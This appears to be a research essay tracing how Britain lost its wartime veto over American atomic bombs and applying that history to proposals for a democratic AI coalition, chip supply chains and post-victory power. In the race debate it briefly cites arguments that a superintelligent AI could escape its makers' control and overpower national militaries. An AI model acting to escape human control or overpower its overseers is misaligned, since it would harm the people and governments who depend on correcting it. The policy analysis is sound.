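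By the summer of 1942 the Americans were planning an $85 million programme. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and recommended a merger. But the Americans now had less reason to merge. In January 1943 they restricted the exchange of information to what Britain could use during the war, which excluded most of what they were learning about production plants. Britain considered building its own plants but could not have finished them in time, so Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore cooperation.

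Uranium was harder for the Americans to replace. The richest known ore was in the Belgian Congo, British investors held about 30 percent of the company that mined it, and the Belgian government in exile was in London. In June 1944 the Americans and British set up a joint trust to buy the ore.

### The promises of 1943 and 1944

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) explains that the two countries were pooling their resources to finish the bomb sooner, and that "a far greater expense has fallen upon the United States". The two leaders added a promise about the postwar years at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944.

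| Promise | Where | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Never to use the bomb against each other | Quebec | Ended in January 1948 |
| Not to use it against others without each other's consent | Quebec | Britain consented in July 1945; ended in January 1948 |
| Not to give information to others without mutual consent | Quebec | Weakened to prior consultation in January 1948 |
| Britain to accept the president's terms for commercial use of atomic energy after the war | Quebec | Ended in January 1948 |
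| Full collaboration after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, until both agreed to stop | Hyde Park | Mostly broken in 1946; ended in January 1948 |

The consent rule applied equally to both countries, but only the United States would have bombs soon, so in practice the rule gave Britain a veto. In return, Churchill gave the American president control over any commercial benefits Britain might draw from the project. The Americans had suspected that Britain wanted their industrial secrets for use after the war, and this clause was meant to reassure them.

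The agreement also gave Britain less access to information than the phrase "full and effective" suggests. Scientists working on the same problem could share everything, but a new Combined Policy Committee had to approve any special arrangements for sharing information about large plants. The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. The agreement therefore guaranteed Britain access to the science, where it was already strong, but not to the engineering knowledge it most lacked.

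The Hyde Park memorandum went further. According to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), whose title uses the British code name for the project, collaboration was to continue "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On a plain reading, neither country could end it alone. But the memorandum was a private understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt told hardly anyone about it, and when he died in April 1945, his officials could not find the American copy. Someone had misfiled it among naval papers, apparently because the title sounded naval.

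### Britain gives its consent

In April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, told London that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July and drop one on Japan in August. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* reports that Anderson then asked Churchill for authority to agree, and that Churchill initialled the request on 1 July. As far as his scientific adviser could later establish, the Cabinet never discussed it. Churchill had earlier refused even to tell the ministers in charge of the armed services about the project.

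On 4 July, twelve days before the first test, Wilson announced that Britain agreed. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that both governments had agreed that the United States should use the weapon against Japan.

The Americans evidently took the rule seriously enough to get Britain's consent and record it. But Britain did not want to refuse, so we can't tell from this episode whether a refusal would have stopped them. At the same meeting, the committee gave the United States all the uranium the joint trust would receive until the war ended. According to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation*, the British members pointed out that this would leave their country with no reserve.

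### "Full and effective cooperation"

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a short statement that they wanted "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. In a longer memorandum, Anderson and General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, suggested terms for a new agreement. These would have reduced Britain's right of consent to a right of prior consultation, and limited full exchange to basic science. So more than two years before Britain formally gave up its veto, its negotiators had shown that they would accept less.

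The negotiations failed in the spring of 1946. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an American history by Arneson, sets out both sides' arguments. The Americans said that the United Nations Charter would require them to register a new agreement, and that making it public could wreck UN talks on international control of atomic energy. They also worried that Britain, which would be badly exposed in another war, was about to build reactors to make plutonium.

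Attlee complained to Truman that Britain had voluntarily given up its atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to help in restarting it. Athens's allies were in a similar position after they switched to contributing money instead of ships. Attlee added that the Americans seemed happy to cooperate over uranium, where they benefited, but much less so where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that he had never understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover the design and construction of plants, and that nobody had told him it did.

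The Groves and Anderson memorandum gives Truman's reading some support. The Hyde Park memorandum supports Attlee's, because it promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes. American officials privately recognised that Britain had a grievance. In November 1947 Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, warned colleagues not to give anyone grounds to accuse them of "stalling". According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he said some people felt they had already stalled more than once.

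By then US law prevented most cooperation. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, on 1 August 1946. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission and barred the government from giving other countries "restricted data", which covered the design and manufacture of weapons and the production of their materials, with no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements when they voted, and the International Churchill Society (2013) says they found out in 1947. Churchill later claimed that McMahon had told him there would have been no such act if McMahon had seen the Quebec Agreement.

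### How Britain gave up its veto

The McMahon Act restricted information, not the use of weapons, so Britain kept its right to consent to their use. That right lasted another 17 months and ended only because Britain agreed to end it.

One of the Americans' two reasons for reopening talks in late 1947 was the consent rule. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had found out about it and wanted it gone. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, the defence secretary, Forrestal, describes a meeting where Lovett told them that Britain had wanted the rule partly because it feared retaliation if the United States used the bomb in Europe. Vandenberg said he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed to meet the American aims.

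The other reason was uranium. Under a temporary arrangement of 1946, Britain and the United States each received half of the new ore. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its share piled up to about 3,200 tons while the Americans were running short. An official of the new US Atomic Energy Commission said that some of its operations would have had to close without more ore, according to the State Department's collected papers for 1948. Britain therefore had ore that the United States, the alliance's leading member, badly needed and could not easily find elsewhere.

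British negotiators arrived in December with orders not to ship a pound of the stockpile. Lovett told Congress's atomic energy committee how the Americans persuaded them, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948). The Americans argued that no part of the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. The British took this argument to London and came back ready to agree.

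The State Department had opposed making uranium an explicit condition of Marshall Plan aid, partly because it did not want to appear to be using Europe's poverty to obtain atomic materials. But Britain was close to running out of dollars and badly needed the aid, and the Americans sped up the talks to keep uranium out of the congressional debate on the aid. The British did not need a threat to see that they might lose the aid if the talks failed.

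The agreement of 7 January 1948 declared earlier atomic agreements between the governments "null and of no effect", with a few exceptions that did not include the consent rule. The United States would receive the whole output of the Belgian Congo for two years and could draw on Britain's stockpile if that was not enough. By the agreed figures, Britain needed about 2,030 tons to the end of 1949, including reserves, which left more than a third of the stockpile to spare.

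In return, Britain regained its commercial freedom, because the president's power over its civil use of atomic energy ended too. It kept its seats on the committee and enough uranium for two reactors. The Americans also agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. But Lovett told Congress that this exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor", and Arneson later conceded that the United States had shared less than Britain wanted.

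The British ambassador, Lord Inverchapel, said he expected the partnership to develop and extend rapidly. If his government gave up the veto partly to win the Americans' goodwill, it got little in return. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official American history, describes a breakdown in cooperation later that year, after a dispute over Cyril Smith, a metallurgist whom the Americans had planned to let discuss plutonium with British scientists.

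The governments recorded the deal in the committee's minutes. Lovett explained that it did not need the Senate's approval because it was informal and temporary. Churchill had gained the veto through a document that bypassed the legislature, and the Attlee government gave it up the same way. The agreement was still secret in April 1954 (Hansard, 1954).

### A promise that Truman's advisers deleted

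In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration. Attlee flew to Washington, where Truman assured him on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better. *Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup, 1950), an American diplomat's note of the exchange, adds that the official account left it out.

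Truman's advisers had recommended that he make no commitment restricting the United States. The next day Lovett reminded him of the trouble the Quebec Agreement had caused in Congress. The final communiqué said only that Truman wanted to keep Attlee informed of developments that might change the situation. The Americans then asked the British to remove the earlier promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

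In seven years Britain had gone from a right of consent to a promise of consultation, and then to an American wish to keep it informed. It regained a narrower check because American bombers had been based on its territory since the Berlin blockade of 1948. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that using those bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". This covered only attacks launched from Britain, and the quoted wording was open to dispute.

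### Why the check failed

The most obvious explanation, that the Americans no longer needed British help, fits the years from 1942 to 1946 well. The exchange of information first shrank in January 1943, before any major spy case and without Congress being involved, because the American project had outgrown the British one. The explanation fits 1947 less well, because the Americans then needed Britain's uranium. Britain could have withheld the ore, but this would have weakened the American arsenal it was counting on to deter the Soviet Union, and Britain might also have lost economic aid. A junior ally gains little leverage from a contribution if withholding it would hurt the ally as much as the leader.

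Secrecy probably deprived Britain of information it might otherwise have received. Congress did not know about the promise to Britain, and McMahon's reported remark suggests that the law might have made an exception if Congress had known. Openness might not have saved the veto, however, since secrecy had allowed it to exist in the first place. When Vandenberg and Hickenlooper learned of the consent rule, they tried to abolish it, and the Senate would have been very unlikely to approve such a rule in a public treaty after the war.

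A law passed by Congress stopped most exchanges of information, and Congress's control of foreign aid put pressure on Britain to give up its veto and its uranium. Ikenberry expects democratic institutions to make a leading state's promises more believable. Here they had the opposite effect, because the president had made his promise without them. The guarantee that Britain and the United States offered France in 1919 failed for a similar reason, although President Wilson did send it to the Senate.

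Spying did less to end Britain's say over the bomb than is often claimed. In early 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had belonged to it. This strengthened the case for a strict law. But the exchange of information was already in trouble, and the complaints about the veto in 1947 were about American freedom of action, not leaks. A better-placed Soviet spy, Donald Maclean, went undetected while he served as one of the secretaries at the talks that ended the veto.

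### The British bomb and the 1958 agreement

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had argued the previous October for one with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". According to the British Academy, Britain's motives for keeping its own bomb over the following decades included insurance in case the United States withdrew its protection, and some thought the weapons would help Britain restrain the Americans in a crisis.

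Britain could do this because some of what it had gained from the alliance was beyond American control. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and they took their knowledge home. The Americans had kept them away from the plants that made plutonium, so they knew much less about producing it, and Britain had to work out most of that engineering for itself.

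The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which gave the United States a reason to reconsider. That autumn the American and British governments discussed a combined programme that might have given Britain some American-made bombs. In February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had spied for the Soviet Union while working on the British team at Los Alamos. Hewlett and Duncan gave their account of what followed the heading "Fuchs and failure". The Fuchs case probably did more harm than Nunn May's because it came while an agreement was still possible, though the two sides had not settled who would build and store the weapons.

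Britain tested its own atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, but the Americans tested a far more powerful hydrogen device less than a month later. A new American law in 1954 allowed only limited exchanges of information on military uses. Britain decided that year to build its own hydrogen bomb.

The order of events in late 1957 helps to separate the effect of the Soviet threat from that of Britain's own progress:

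- On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that its rockets might soon be able to reach American cities.
- On 25 October President Eisenhower, after meeting Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, undertook to ask Congress to change the law.
- On 8 November Britain carried out its first successful test of a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range.

Eisenhower therefore made his promise before the test had succeeded, and Sputnik better explains its timing. But Congress opened the most sensitive weapons information only to allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and Britain was the only one that had. Other NATO members faced the same Soviet rockets, and several received American nuclear weapons that stayed in American custody, but they did not learn how to build them. Britain's own capability best explains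 why it alone got an exception.

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force, on 3 July 1958. It restored the exchange of information on weapon design, and a later amendment also let them trade nuclear materials and parts. In some respects it gave Britain more than it had lost in 1946, and it rested on an act of Congress rather than a president's private promise.

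Britain did not regain its veto over the use of American atomic bombs. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy told Macmillan about the planned blockade shortly before announcing it and spoke to him often afterwards, but did not need his consent. Two months later the United States cancelled Skybolt, an American missile that Britain was counting on to keep its bombers effective. Macmillan persuaded Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles instead, and Britain later bought their successor, Trident. Britain can fire its Trident missiles without American permission, but it relies on the United States to supply and service them.

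## What would a democratic AI coalition look like, and what would each member hold?

Britain used its scientists, its share of the uranium and, later, its air bases to bargain over the atomic bomb. In a democratic AI coalition, the allies would bargain mainly with chips, the factories and machines that make them, and sites for data centres. Proposals for such a coalition describe what it would do in much more detail than how its members would make decisions.

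### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people, to give whoever has it complete military dominance. He therefore wants an American-led alliance of democracies to build it well before China does.

Four months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build it quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that more and more countries would accept, until even the coalition's worst adversaries preferred the same bargain to fighting a superior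 enemy.

Both he and his company returned to the idea in 2026, in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) and in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| Proposal | Who belongs | What counts as winning | Who decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The United States and democratic allies | A lead of about two years, until the United States is sure to win | The United States enforces safety rules and offers China a deal |
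| Amodei, October 2024 | Democracies, then countries that accept the bargain | A clear advantage, which might become permanent | Democracies, by no stated procedure |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The United States and democratic allies | A lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, with no final victory | Democracies, by no stated procedure |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies, then others that meet the coalition's standards, ideally everyone | Being best placed to contain and outcompete repressive states | Sovereign states that coordinate with one another |

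The June 2026 version comes closest to an alliance because it includes mutual defence. Amodei wants members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules, and jointly ensure they have enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing power. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, such as oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures as well as commanders.

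These safeguards would protect citizens from their own governments. Amodei also says that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which would protect a member's domestic policy from its partners. Neither protection would give Japan or France a say over what the United States did with its AI abroad.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors he feared might misuse it. His main fear about democracies is that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes oversight within each country, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

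Aschenbrenner is the most specific about what should follow a victory. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He gives the allies no part in negotiating or enforcing this deal, though he hopes the winners would let very different values flourish, as he thinks the American constitution does.

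Policy researchers have suggested more institutional versions. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (Lawfare, July 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and use their control of the chip supply chain to stop outsiders from undercutting those two commitments. Members would therefore accept duties to one another as well as a common policy towards China.

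### What would count as defeating China?

Anthropic doesn't think the competition has a finish line. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American companies release models that China can't match until 2029 or 2030, but the contest continues, so even this long lead wouldn't necessarily be decisive.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two in AI would be decisive, and he compares it to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against at least 20,000 Iraqis. For a two-year lead in AI to equal a 20-year lead in weapons, military technology would have to advance ten times faster than usual. He expects roughly that, because he thinks superintelligence could compress a century of progress into less than a decade.

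Amodei goes further, writing that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Those armies are about 500 years apart, so the comparison, taken literally, would require progress more than 150 times faster than usual. No one has evidence to settle which of these speeds, if either, is realistic.

The coalition would also have to turn its lead in AI models into a lead in usable weapons. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks why so many people treat models as decisive and pay little attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. Suppose the coalition's AI designs a new weapon 24 months before China's does, but the coalition takes 18 months to build it and China takes 6. The coalition would then have the weapon only 12 months before China. Aschenbrenner argues that AI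 would soon run robot factories that could build more factories, so the leader in AI would pull ahead in production too. But China already has the larger manufacturing industry, so it might start with an advantage.

China's nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle to a decisive lead. China has about 600 warheads, according to most outside estimates from 2025. If a surprise attack destroyed 99 percent of them, six would remain, and each could destroy a large part of a city. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even this. He imagines sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and enough interceptors to stop whatever China still launched.

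Amodei, however, isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with much better AI, though he discusses this mainly as a danger from autocracies. If his doubt is justified, nuclear weapons might not protect China from a democratic coalition either. But a government could hardly test an attack on a nuclear power beforehand, and would have to be nearly certain of success before relying on one.

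In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power too suddenly for other states to keep up or intervene, and also defeated nuclear deterrence. If either condition fails, China could fall far behind in AI, lose markets and influence, and still be able to destroy American and allied cities.

A coalition could therefore win in at least two senses. It could outpace China, which would leave a hostile, nuclear-armed government in place, or it could become able to disarm China. Amodei calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991". In 1991, the Soviet Union collapsed, but its nuclear arsenal survived, mostly in Russian hands.

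### The case against a race

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI that outperforms people at almost everything, so whichever country built it first would lose control to its own machines. He would prefer that the United States and China each ban such systems at home, out of self-interest, and keep using AI as a tool for narrower purposes.

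Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They then argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake, for three reasons:

- China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres and chip factories to stop it.
- An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower those of the United States if its makers lost control of it. A race would leave less time to make it safe.
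- Whoever controlled the AI would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

Many of the chip factories are in Taiwan, so the first danger would fall partly on people who had no say in how fast the United States raced.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The scores below are invented and show how much one country gains from each choice.

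| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning is safe | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if winning is dangerous | 3 | 2 |

If winning is safe, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by holding back. If winning is dangerous, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does too. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections can then be enough to prevent a race, because they make each side more confident that the other is holding back.

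Much depends on how dangerous winning would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that the faster AI gained the ability to defeat a great power's army, the harder it would be to control. They take no position on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI.

Aschenbrenner replies that an agreement to hold back would be unstable, because if a few months' lead is decisive, a country could cheat and win before anyone stopped it. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to detect cheating, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. By 2026 companies were selling their most advanced models to ordinary customers and developing new ones with much the same chips and staff. Inspectors might still find the largest data centres, but they would have trouble working out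 what they were for.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead makes it easier to be careful. A coalition could delay for six months to make its AI safer if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. But he admits that the temptation to strike first would be "tremendous" while that lead was being built.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes Amodei's three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and eventually the whole world would do the same. Amodei thus concedes part of the critics' case about the danger, but he still wants democracies to stay ahead of China, which limits how much they can slow down.

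Some critics also question the motives behind talk of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have used fear of China since 2018 to resist regulation and win military contracts, and that talk of a race may misrepresent what China wants from AI. It accepts that some people who describe a race are sincere. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese rivals had fewer chips and other countries bought American AI, so its claims about the competition need independent support. Anthropic's case for slowing down is harder to explain by self-interest.

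### Who holds what

The table gives rough estimates of how soon the United States could do without its allies, based on announced plans and how long similar projects have taken.

| Resource | Main holders | Could the United States replace the allied share? |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced models | United States, with China behind | It barely depends on allies now |
| Design of AI chips | United States | It barely depends on allies now |
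| Production of advanced chips | Taiwan, then South Korea and the United States | Partly, by about 2030 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, with German optics | Probably not for a decade or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, then American-owned Micron | Partly, by about 2030 |
| Chipmaking chemicals and other equipment | Japan and the United States | Over several years, item by item |
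| Electricity | China, then the United States | Yes, if it builds quickly enough |

**Models.** Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it calls such estimates uncertain. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Google DeepMind does much of its research in London but has an American owner, and France's Mistral has not matched the leaders. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, every leading AI company is in the United States.

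**Computing power.** Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if it tightened its export rules. This lead isn't wholly American, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but relies on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines to make them.

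**Chip production.** Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. It began large-scale production in Arizona in late 2024, and in 2025 it said about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. Taiwan's government requires TSMC's foreign plants to stay at least a generation behind those on the island. South Korea's Samsung is building a factory in Texas. The American company Intel also makes advanced chips but has much less experience making them for other firms.

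A TSMC factory in Arizona would keep working if Taiwan's government refused to export chips, but TSMC would still own it and employ many of the engineers who know how to run it. The United States could probably keep it open in an emergency, but it would run less efficiently than usual.

**Lithography.** Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn the idea into a machine that could run in a factory. American start-ups are working on alternatives, but they are far from being able to supply a chip industry.

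The Netherlands also depends on the United States. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, so the United States could stop production of new machines as surely as the Netherlands could stop their export. A Dutch refusal would also take time to hurt chipmakers, because they could keep using the machines they already own. They would first run short of spare parts and servicing.

**Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, made roughly four fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. Micron has relied heavily on factories in Asia and is building new ones in Idaho. A Korean refusal to supply would hurt sooner than a Dutch one, probably within months, because every new AI chip needs new memory.

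**Chemicals and equipment.** Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography and the machines that apply them. American companies make other essential chipmaking equipment and most of the software for designing chips. America's allies would find both very hard to replace.

**Energy.** China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China had added about as much capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, while American capacity barely grew. Allies and partners can offer sites and power. The United Arab Emirates is building a campus with American companies that it plans to expand to 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. But the United States has plenty of gas, land and money, and permits and power lines slow it down most.

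The allies therefore contribute mainly to making chips. No single ally controls the whole process, and most of the steps are useless without the others. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could each disrupt the whole chain by refusing to supply it, but each would also lose its largest customers.

### What exists already

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, is the closest existing match for the proposed coalition. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on wider access to AI. The European Commission signed the declaration for the European Union in June, according to its *Commission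 signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

Some members, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies. These two were the eighth and ninth to sign, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The initiative is a framework for cooperation on minerals, energy, chips and data centres. It is not an alliance, because its members do not promise to defend each other.

The countries that matter most for chips did not all start with the same status. The Netherlands was not among the seven, though *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish research institute Real Instituto Elcano, counts it as a founding participant. The paper lists Taiwan and the European Union as guests at that stage. It also argues that Europe has less bargaining power than ASML's position suggests, because Europe has no common industrial policy for chips.

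The United States largely decides which countries can buy American AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 close partners almost unrestricted access and capped sales to most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. American rules can also cover foreign products made with American technology, which gives Washington influence over what Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies sell to China.

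Washington has mostly asked allies to join restrictions that it designed. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. But the United States can loosen the restrictions without any ally's consent. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue.

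The restrictions work only if other countries help enforce them. Anthropic cites a report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use, so the governments of the countries hosting the data centres can help close this gap or leave it open.

Allied governments have no general right to use the most powerful American models. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Britain has better access than most because its AI Security Institute tests some American models before their release, by voluntary agreement with the companies. The institute can warn a company about a model but cannot forbid its release.

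The United States deals with China about AI largely on its own. Kumari reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes China's Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI.

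In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI to obtain limits on both countries. But Aschenbrenner expects China to accept second place once it knows it cannot win. If Salib is right, a coalition that offered China permanent second place would have to give up part of its lead or keep competing with a nuclear-armed rival that had not accepted defeat.

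## Would the coalition keep its mutual checks after winning?

If the democratic AI coalition gained a decisive lead over China, its members might stay friends and keep their treaty in force even if their checks on one another disappeared. Whether those checks survived would depend mostly on what the United States still needed from its partners, and on whether the partners had placed anything beyond US control beforehand.

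### Would the leader still need its allies?

Since 1990, allies have restrained the United States mainly by withholding soldiers, territory and signatures. AI could make allied soldiers and territory less valuable. Crewless aircraft and ships would reduce the need for allied troops, and longer-range ones would reduce the need for allied airfields. Britain earned a place in the atomic project through its scientists, but the United States could manage without foreign specialists too if AI could do research as well as people.

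AI can't replace everything, though. A radar in Greenland is useful because of where Greenland is. The best evidence of whether bases still give their owner a check will come the next time an ally closes them to a military operation. They do if the operation shrinks or moves, as the invasion of Iraq did after Turkey's refusal in 2003, but not if it goes ahead unchanged.

The allies' strongest remaining asset is their control of the chip supply, but withholding chips would slow the growth of American computing power without reducing what the United States already has. Suppose that computing power would normally double every year, and the allies stop supplying chips and the machines to make them. A year later, the United States would have about as much computing power as on the day of the refusal, half of what it had expected. That could decide a close race, but it would matter much less if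 existing chips had already given the United States a decisive lead. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, calls TSMC and ASML irreplaceable for now. It says this could change if the United States builds its own industry, or once it owns enough chips to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all mental work.

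The allies would also have to act together. Forethought's work-in-progress research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that the other democracies form a group first and then bargain with the United States. They could threaten to withhold chips, sell to China instead, or ban their citizens from working on American projects. The note concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they thought they were about to lose all their power. It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little. But a concession that small for the United States probably wouldn't restrain it much.

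Trade gives the leader another reason to keep its allies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) predicts that most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States, because most factories and workers are there. For example, American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. The German firm might keep most of the profit if several American AI companies competed for the work, but a single seller could take most of it.

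There could well be only one seller of advanced AI. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US president may be able to use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. This could in effect ban large training runs outside a single government project. Even if there were many sellers, robots in Germany would give the German government leverage only if they kept working after an American company switched off its software.

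### Could one member outgrow the others?

In recent history, economies have grown at roughly steady rates. If two countries grow at the same rate and one starts eight times larger, it stays eight times larger. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought represents this with the equation

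Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size, so the larger of two separate economies always grows faster.

Suppose two blocs that do not trade start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, and at first grow by 3 and 2 percent a year. The larger bloc produces 69 percent of the total after 20 years, 86 percent after 30 and 98 percent after 33. Four months later the equation gives it infinite output. The equation must therefore fail at some point, but the larger bloc could be far ahead by then.

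The United States produces about a quarter of world output. It couldn't outgrow the rest of the world on its own, because other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Forethought thinks that in the most likely version of this scenario, they extend today's export controls on chips and outgrow the authoritarian countries.

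The same thing could then happen within the winning bloc. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc, much as the allies in Acemoglu and colleagues' model should refuse to remove the rival that protects them. Forethought doubts that this would stop a bloc of democracies, because a shared ideology might unite its members and they might use AI to make binding promises not to split.

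A shared ideology would help keep the bloc together but wouldn't necessarily keep its members equal. If the bloc produced 55 percent of world output, including 25 percent from the United States, the other members could still outweigh the United States by acting together. They could not if AI made the US economy much larger. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States could then dominate the bloc without excluding anyone, because its partners would have less and less to withhold.

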